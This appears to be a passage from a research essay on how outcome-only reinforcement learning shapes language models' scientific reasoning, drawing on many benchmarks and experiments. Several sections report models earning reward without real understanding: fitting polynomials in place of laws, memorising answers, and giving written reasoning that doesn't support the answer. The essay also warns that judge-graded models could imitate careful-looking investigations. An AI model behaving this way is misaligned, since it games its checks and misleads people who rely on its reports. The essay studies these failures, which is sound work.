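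Other experiments suggest that the spread is partial. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped responses to 50 training questions by the structure of their reasoning, and found that RLVR had concentrated them in a few recurring forms. The paper uses this convergence to detect which questions a model trained on, which can only work if responses to other questions converge less.

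Training on some questions can also hold back learning on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that RLVR favours improvement on easy problems, which hinders learning on hard ones. It also finds that attempts to correct this make the model forget how to solve some easier problems.

The combined policy requires a model to match its method to the type of question, and there is only partial evidence that training teaches this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions (calculating step by step), backward solutions (undoing the steps from a known result), or a mix of both. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the backward-only model on problems that ask for a starting value, where working backwards is the natural strategy, but didn't improve it on problems that ask for the result of a calculation. The model taught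 both methods improved on every group of problems. So training can strengthen a method on one type of question and not on another, but the experiment doesn't show this happening in a model that can choose between methods.

The text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues provide some counter-evidence. The default tool works in most games, so most rewarded games use it. Before reinforcement learning, well-trained models switched tools almost exactly as often as an ideal observer would expect the default to have failed permanently. After reinforcement learning, their decisions moved towards the better choice rather than the familiar one when the evidence in a game conflicted with what was usual, although rewarding the default so often might have been expected to have the opposite effect. This held for all six combinations of training objective and group size.

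These games show that outcome-only reward doesn't necessarily favour familiar answers. But the reward depended on winning, and a player who stuck with a faulty answer key lost. The reward therefore never favoured a familiar answer that was wrong, as it does when an answer key repeats a mistaken view.

### Falling back on familiar solutions

If training strengthens the habit of recall, trained models should give a familiar solution even when a problem no longer calls for it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested for this by changing the conditions of well-known problems. The classic puzzle about breeding rabbits has the Fibonacci sequence as its answer. In the changed version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. One reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci answer. Another was told that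 a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The collection has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. The main measure is accuracy among responses whose opening paragraphs show that the model recognised the new condition. These are some results for altered problems from MATH-500.

| Models | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
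| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 55.5% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 46.3% | 49.6% |

The drop is large for Qwen3 and absent for some of the others. The Qwen3, Gemini and Claude rows each compare two modes of one model, so they show the effect of reasoning at length, not of RLVR. In a related test on altered AIME problems, Jang and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a smaller Qwen3 model after 2,000 tokens. Accuracy on the altered problems rose from 33% to 54%, but accuracy on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%. The model could evidently follow the new condition, but often returned to the familiar solution when it kept writing.

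The closest test of RLVR involves Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers used PPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 47.5% on the altered AIME problems, compared with 63.0% for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The test had only 34 problems, and the margins of error just overlap. At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero again scored lower on this measure, 53.3% against 59.1%, but it recognised the new condition more often, and its accuracy over all responses was slightly higher, 48.9% against 45.8%.

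Some of the answer keys are doubtful as well. One sample problem in the paper asks for all real *x* such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that *x* isn't 1. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly gives only 3 is therefore marked wrong, and its answer counts as evidence of rigidity.

Jang and colleagues show that some reasoning models fall back on familiar solutions, but they acknowledge that they didn't identify which part of reinforcement learning is responsible. Their results don't show that RLVR is the cause.

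*OMEGA* comes closer to answering this question because Sun and colleagues tested the same model before and after GRPO. Accuracy on unfamiliar matrix-rank problems fell by 30 percentage points, from about 70%, while accuracy on the familiar kind rose by 56 points. In another family of problems, accuracy on the unfamiliar ones rose by 10 points, but the responses still used the naive method, which happened to work on the simpler problems.

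The matrix result is from one of seven families, and accuracy is only indirect evidence of method. Still, the result is the best evidence here that RLVR itself can make a model fall back on the methods it practised. The experiment did not depend on wrong answer keys. Rewarding the familiar method on problems where it worked was apparently enough to produce this effect, so penalising true conclusions would add to an existing pressure.

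### Could a model learn wrong keys as exceptions?

A model might memorise the few questions whose keys are wrong and keep its methods for everything else. In the example with perfect reasoning, a model that recalled the accepted view on only the 30 wrongly keyed questions would score 980, the same as one that recalled it on all 600, so the reward doesn't favour the wider habit.

The model then learns whichever is easier. To learn the exceptions, it must tell 30 questions from 570 similar ones, which it can do only by memorising them individually, and that takes repeated training on the same questions. When training includes thousands of questions and only a pass or two over each, a habit that applies to all the recallable questions seems easier to learn.

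Most of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained tolerated having up to 30% of the answer keys wrong, so a few wrong keys evidently don't have to ruin a model's methods. The Qwen models also don't seem to have learned the wrong keys as exceptions. Their average reward in training was lower when more keys were wrong, which suggests that they kept giving answers that the wrong keys rejected.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters probably memorised particular answers without learning a method that produced them. When trained on just eight mathematics questions, it came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a mathematics-specialised Qwen model took 302. At those points, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and Qwen had gained 29.7. Llama's written reasoning also supported its answers less often than Qwen's did.

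These results are weaker evidence about a mistaken view shared by a whole field than about scattered errors, because a model could match the wrong answer keys, and most of the right ones, by recalling the field's view. None of these experiments tested the question directly, which would mean training a model on questions about thrown objects, some with keys from the wrong range formula, and then counting how often it used a sound method on related questions with correct keys.

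## What should we then expect of scientific reasoning?

An outcome-only reward treats all successful methods alike, but training tends to favour the common ones, and an error in the answer key can make training discourage a sound one. These points are consistent with any of three views about science.

If training on final answers leaves a model's methods free, separating methods from conclusions removes most of the worry. Training determines the model's answers to questions that have an answer key, but the model keeps enough ways of reasoning to do original work elsewhere. If training narrows the methods anyway, the separation removes little of the worry, because a model that has lost its unusual methods will also reach fewer unusual conclusions. If the effect depends on the answer key, the concern is where the keys come from. Training on measurements should have different effects from training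 on textbook answers, even with the same algorithm.

The three views overlap, but they predict different results for five kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Methods stay free | Methods narrow anyway | The key decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, with several routes | Right answers, by about as many methods as before | Right answers, by fewer methods | Right answers, with little harm if some methods go |
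| Settled, with a mistaken key | The keyed error on that question, sound methods on related ones | The practised method everywhere, whether or not the keys are right | The keyed error, which spreads when many keys share it |
| Live dispute | The majority's answer, but a good case for either side on request | Whatever case the standard method supports | The answer of the side that wrote the key |
| Open, checkable later | True answers that familiar methods miss | Success only where familiar methods work | Better results after training on measurements than on literature answers |
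| Open, no agreed check | Varied proposals, with arguments specialists can assess | Proposals that resemble one another | Proposals that suit whatever replaces the key |

Each prediction could turn out wrong. These results would count against them.

| Kind of question | Against "methods stay free" | Against "methods narrow anyway" | Against "the key decides" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, with several routes | Method coverage falls as accuracy rises | Coverage holds as accuracy rises | Models that lost methods do worse on related questions |
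| Settled, with a mistaken key | Sound methods become rarer on related questions | Correcting the keys is enough to bring sound methods back | Keys with a shared error leave related answers unchanged |
| Live dispute | The trained model can no longer make the minority's case | The trained model still argues in several independent ways | Swapping one side's keys for the other's changes nothing |
| Open, checkable later | The base model finds more true answers in as many attempts | The trained model succeeds by a method it did not use before | Both kinds of training do equally well |
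| Open, no agreed check | The proposals all rest on one recurring argument | The proposals are as varied as the base model's | Changing the judge leaves the proposals unchanged |

For questions with settled answers, most of the evidence suggests that rewarding only the final answer does not leave a model free in its choice of methods, because the range of methods usually narrowed after training. The experiments used mathematics and puzzles, so applying their results to physics or biology is an extrapolation. The results on OMEGA's matrix problems suggest that losing methods can do harm even when every answer key is correct.

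No one has yet directly tested whether a mistake in answer keys would spread if a whole field shared it. The closest tests in science measure whether a model follows the evidence when a textbook law is wrong.

### When the textbook law is wrong

*NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task puts a model in a simulated world where a familiar law no longer holds, and the model has to find the new law by experiment. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks and that minimal noise in the observations halved their performance.

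Low scores like these could mean that a model keeps using the familiar law, or only that finding any law from data is hard. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) can partly separate the two explanations because it pairs every altered law with its original. Twenty of its laws come from the history of science. In one task, the model receives a formula that contains both versions and a switch between them, and must identify which one applies. In the other, it must write the law without being given any candidates. The table gives some success rates when the model sees four observations and must get the formula exactly right.

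| Model | Choosing, original law | Choosing, altered law | Writing, original law | Writing, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0% |

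Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 picked out an altered law about as often as the original. These models can evidently accept a law that contradicts the textbooks when someone shows it to them. The other three did much worse with altered laws, presumably because they often chose the familiar version.

No model wrote any of the altered historical laws correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge hindered the models, but the small number of observations may matter more. Countless formulas fit four data points. A model that has learned the textbook law can use it to choose among them, which helps it find the original law but not the altered one.

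SciGame's other 24 laws support this milder reading. They come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, so a model could hardly have memorised them. Astra still wrote the original versions correctly 20.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the altered ones, so the altered laws are probably inherently harder. The comparison is rough, though, because the benchmark alters its recent laws differently from its historical ones.

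Requiring the exact formula is also a demanding standard. With eight observations, Astra's formulas predicted the altered recent laws within the permitted error in 65.3% of runs. Zhao and colleagues note that powerful models tend to fit a polynomial, a flexible curve that can match the data without having the form of the law. If any accurate prediction counted as correct, the polynomial would earn the same reward as the law.

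In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulators for 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Each simulator follows a new variant of a published formula, such as one with an extra term for how an earthquake's shaking dies away with distance. A model scores 50 on a problem if it recovers only the published formula and 100 if it finds the whole new law. GPT-6 averaged 72, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58. Ten of the other eleven models averaged between 42 and 53, about what they would get for reproducing the published formula every time.

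The researchers also tested which published formulas each model could write down from a list of the variables alone. All fourteen models could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46. When asked to improve on the published formula using real data, models succeeded more often on problems whose formula few of them could recall. Recalling the accepted formula may have kept models from searching for a better one. But the formulas that every model can recall are also likely to be the best tested, and so the hardest to improve on.

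These results count against the strongest fear, that a model trained on the literature can't accept anything that contradicts it. We can learn little about RLVR from them, because *SciGame*, *DiscoverPhysics* and Huang and colleagues' benchmark all compare finished models. None of them compares a base model with its own RLVR-trained version, as we would need to do to test any of the three views.

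### Models trained on old books

A model trained only on old texts would offer a sharper test, since all of those texts can be wrong about a question that physicists have since settled. Telling a modern model to ignore knowledge from after a certain date isn't a good substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions don't reliably remove that knowledge.

One of the largest historical models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published up to about 1930. Willison quotes its developers on a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

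A convincing yes would require proof that the training data contained nothing from after 1911, which is hard to establish. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because such tools can insert present-day facts into an old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If the model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training data probably included later texts.

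The work on GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, comes closest to the experiment needed to inform this debate. Its developers pretrained the model on 22 billion tokens of text meant to predate 1900, trained it further on physics texts and conversations, and then applied reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning questions, the model has to reason about why 19th-century physics can't explain observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the developers' physics evaluation.

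That score is hard to interpret. The model card gives no score from before the reinforcement learning. It also mentions rewards for physics reasoning and a curriculum based on coherence, so the reward probably depended on more than the final answer. The observations are also a large hint, because people who already know modern physics chose them, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to find out which of many puzzling results mattered.

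Some of the tested physics may also have leaked into the training data. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the extra physics texts run up to 1905, while Planck published his quantum explanation of blackbody radiation, another of the test topics, in 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* adds that the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, and describes a line of models trained without it.

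A direct test of all three views looks feasible with the cleaner base model. Researchers could train one copy by RLVR with answers from 19th-century textbooks as the key, train a second with measurements as the key, and leave a third without RLVR. They could then show all three copies the photoelectric results. If the answer key determines a model's conclusions, the copy trained on textbook answers should defend the old theory more than the copy trained on measurements. If RLVR narrows a model's methods whichever key is used, both trained copies should offer fewer kinds of explanation than the third.

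### Disputes, and rewards that measure opinion

To study an unresolved scientific dispute, we would need a similar experiment with two answer keys, one from each side. Without that experiment, the best guide is what models learn from a reward that explicitly measures a field's opinion.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as such a reward. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked the paper it expected to be cited more. They trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

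This is outcome-only training, and the researchers compared models before and after it. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the training period. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test.

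The answer key here is unusually accurate, since it records which paper had more citations. But citations measure how a field received a paper, not whether the paper was right. A result does well by this measure if many people cite it to refute it. True results that the field ignores do badly, and Mendel's 1866 paper on peas would have lost most comparisons for over thirty years.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive, with no time limit, so Mendel would eventually get credit. But the training labels can count only citations already received, so training rewards a few years of popularity and not recognition that comes late.

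They then used the judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, this model writes a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An idea can earn a high reward without being true or even feasible. When the starting paper was *The Invisible Leash*, the trained model proposed a bonus for responses that leave the base model's most likely paths and still look promising. The idea is sensible, though other researchers were already working on rewards for exploration.

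Other models rated the new ideas higher for potential impact than ideas from the model before training. This fits the view that the key determines the outcome, because training moved the proposals towards what the reward measured. Tong and colleagues didn't measure how varied the proposals were, so we can't tell from their results whether the model's ways of finding ideas became narrower.

A reward can favour accepted opinion even when nobody intends it to. *Sci-CoE* uses keyed answers for at most 10% of its questions and then trains on questions without any. The model writes several solutions to each question and several ways of checking them, and a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes:

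reward = (number of checks passed) / (number of checks).

Suppose that nine of ten checks on a disputed question assume the majority's theory. An answer that agrees with the theory scores 0.9, and the minority's answer scores 0.1. When the method scores the checks themselves, it treats any solution that passes more than 80% of them as correct. The tenth check rejects the majority's answer, so it can't earn a positive score for consistency. The method also gives a higher reward to checks that resemble the average check.

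*Sci-CoE* recognises that checks that share an error can agree with one another without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so it adds a bonus for varied checks. The bonus may help when the errors are accidental, but it can do less when every text the model has read makes the same assumption.

A model graded by answer keys from the literature, by citations or by agreement among checks is rewarded for matching an opinion. Where scientists still disagree, this should push its conclusions towards the majority's, as the third view predicts. No one has measured how strong this effect is, and none of this evidence shows whether the model could still argue the minority's case if asked.

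### Open questions that experiments or proofs can settle

Measurements can help with this problem because they can confirm an answer that the literature contradicts. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) stresses that scientific evidence comes from surroundings that a model "cannot rewrite after seeing the result". This position paper describes GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that designs peptides, has robots make them and tests them in a laboratory. Over five rounds, the measurements changed which biological targets the system pursued, which tests it ran and which mechanisms it considered. The paper is the developers' account of one system, and it doesn't describe RLVR or compare a trained model with its base model.

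Cost is the main obstacle to using such experiments as a training reward. Lochab and colleagues' training runs were small by industry standards, but they still produced 160,000 responses to check. A laboratory can't run that many experiments for one training run, so developers use simulators or results that others have already measured.

A simulator shows what models can and can't learn from measured outcomes. *DiscoverPhysics* has 22 worlds with strange physics, such as invisible particles, forces that change over time or extra dimensions. The model places test particles, watches them move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes if its predictions are accurate on new particles and a judge scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%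 on a single attempt and 36.4% within five.

Wiemann and colleagues infer from the gap between scores with one and five attempts that reinforcement learning could raise these scores substantially, but they add that such an increase wouldn't show a general gain in scientific ability. Claude passed only 11 of the 22 worlds in five attempts, and in those 11 it succeeded in about 53% of attempts. If it had the same 26.4% chance per attempt in every world, it would pass about 78% of them in five attempts. Outcome-only training could make Claude more reliable in the 11 worlds it passed, but would have no success to reinforce in the others unless many more attempts produced one.

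Many of the failures came from too little experimenting. In one world, the force changes over time, and a model that measured it at too few moments missed the change. GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round.

GPT-5.5 also had the lowest prediction error of all eleven models, although Claude passed more worlds. A reward for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour GPT-5.5's habit of refining a law over Claude's habit of revising it. The two models' average explanation scores were close (0.59 and 0.61), so the difference between them shouldn't be overstated, but it illustrates how a reward based on measurements can fail to distinguish an explanation from a good fit.

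Real data raise the same problem. In the part of their benchmark that uses published measurements, Huang and colleagues scored each proposed law separately on how well it predicted new data and whether it made scientific sense. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models' laws differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the difference in fit was very large, this rose to 66.4%.

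The true relation may be somewhat stronger. The researchers took their standards of validity from the source papers, so a correct but unorthodox law could lose marks for breaking a rule that the field wrongly accepts. Some rules, such as requiring sensible behaviour at extreme values, are less likely to be wrong.

Yang and colleagues observe that if two mechanisms produce the same readings, collecting more readings won't distinguish them, and someone has to think of a different measurement. Similarly, in the ball problem, a reward based on where the ball lands would still accept the response with the halved angle, because that error gives an angle that works.

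So with measurements, a model's conclusions don't have to follow the field's opinion, as the third view predicts, but its reasoning may still be poor. The proper test would compare training on measurements with training on answers from the literature, which neither *DiscoverPhysics* nor the real-data problems do.

Mathematics has the most reliable check for open questions, because people or programs can verify a proof without an answer key. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture evidently wasn't confined to accepted answers or to the standard methods for the problem.

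That success is a poor test of outcome-only rewards, though, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of it came from RLVR, and no one has published a comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning. If the training did reward complete proofs, the reward would have covered every step of the argument, unlike a reward for a final number.

### Open questions with no agreed check

Some scientific conclusions come with no proof to check and can't soon be tested by experiment. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains why these are difficult for language models: a discovery is by definition missing from the training data, but so is a hallucination, a false claim that the model invents. The paper pictures discoveries as a narrow frontier of conjectures with a vast expanse of falsehoods beyond it, and argues that even this frontier doesn't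 fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. A reader who sees only an unfamiliar conclusion therefore has little reason to believe it.

*NOVA* shows why a fairly good judge doesn't solve the problem. In its model of discovery, an AI system proposes claims, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system learns from what the verifier accepted. Let *M* be the share of proposals that are true and new, *U* the share that are false, *r* the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim and δ the chance that it accepts a false one. Among *N* proposals, it accepts roughly

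N · r · M new discoveries and N · δ · U errors.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and only 1% of false ones. Early on, 10% of 10,000 proposals are new and true, 50% are false, and the rest repeat known results. The verifier accepts 900 discoveries and 50 errors. Later, after the easy discoveries have run out, only 0.1% of another 10,000 proposals are new and true, and 60% are false. The verifier now accepts 9 discoveries and 60 errors, so 87% of the claims it accepts as new are false, even though its error rates have not changed.

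Those errors can also affect later work. In the paper's simplest version of retraining, each round multiplies the odds of an accepted claim over one not yet found by exp(η), where η is the strength of the feedback. With η = 0.5, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 148, whether the accepted claim is true or not. Tying each update to a fixed base distribution, much as a KL penalty does, limits this effect. With a tie of strength λ, the odds can grow by at most a factor of exp(η/λ), about 7.4 for λ = 0.25. The model can then still find other claims, but the tie can't supply an idea that was missing from the start.

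The reasoning behind a conclusion matters most in this situation, because the argument and the data are the only grounds for accepting it. Suppose a specialist reads the arguments for the 9 discoveries and 60 errors from the later stage, and accepts 90% of the arguments for true claims and 10% of those for false ones. The specialist would accept about 8 true claims and 6 false ones, so 57% of the accepted claims would be true.

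Now suppose the system gives a second argument for each claim by a different method, and the specialist judges it with the same accuracy. If errors in the two arguments are independent, about 7.3 true claims and 0.6 false ones survive, so 92% of the surviving claims are true. If the second argument rewords the first and hides the same mistake, the figure stays at 57%. The numbers are invented, but they show why having several methods matters more here than on a question with a correct answer key. A model that always uses one reliable method loses little when there is such a key, but a second independent argument may be the best evidence available when there isn't.

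This is a reason not to rely on the view that only the answer key matters. If training has narrowed the range of methods the model uses, as it often did in mathematics, the model does worse on open questions even when every answer key used in training was correct. We don't know how much worse to expect, because nobody has measured method coverage on open scientific questions before and after RLVR.

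Readers also need arguments they can trust. RLVR can leave a model with written reasoning that doesn't support its answer. This hardly matters for a complete proof, because a valid proof supports its conclusion however the model thought of it. It matters a great deal when the argument depends on claims that a reader can't easily check, such as a report that the model considered other explanations and the data ruled them out. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents working in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers.

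A model also can't reliably choose the best of its own ideas. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models at some point proposed laws about as good as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones. When a model made several attempts and chose one itself, it gained only a small part of the improvement that choosing the best attempt would have given.

One response is to grade the investigation directly. In *Apodex Discovery*, a company's technical report, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) score a system's recorded work on its use of tools, repair of errors, treatment of alternatives, coherence, evidence and care about scope. The judge isn't shown the correct outcome or the system's identity, and it reads only visible actions, not private reasoning. They argue that this may sometimes be the only feasible kind of evaluation for truly open-ended questions. They use the scores to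 evaluate systems and suggest repairs, and don't report training a model on them with RLVR.

Using such scores as a reward would be risky. In *SciGame*, a judge rated explanations after seeing the correct law. On the altered versions of recent laws, where GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments, its explanations averaged 0.815 out of 1, but its predictions scored 0.060 and it found the exact law in only 1.4% of runs. The judge gave these explanations high marks even though it had seen the correct law, and a judge that hadn't seen it would have even less to check them against. A model trained on that judge's scores could learn to imitate how careful investigations are usually written.
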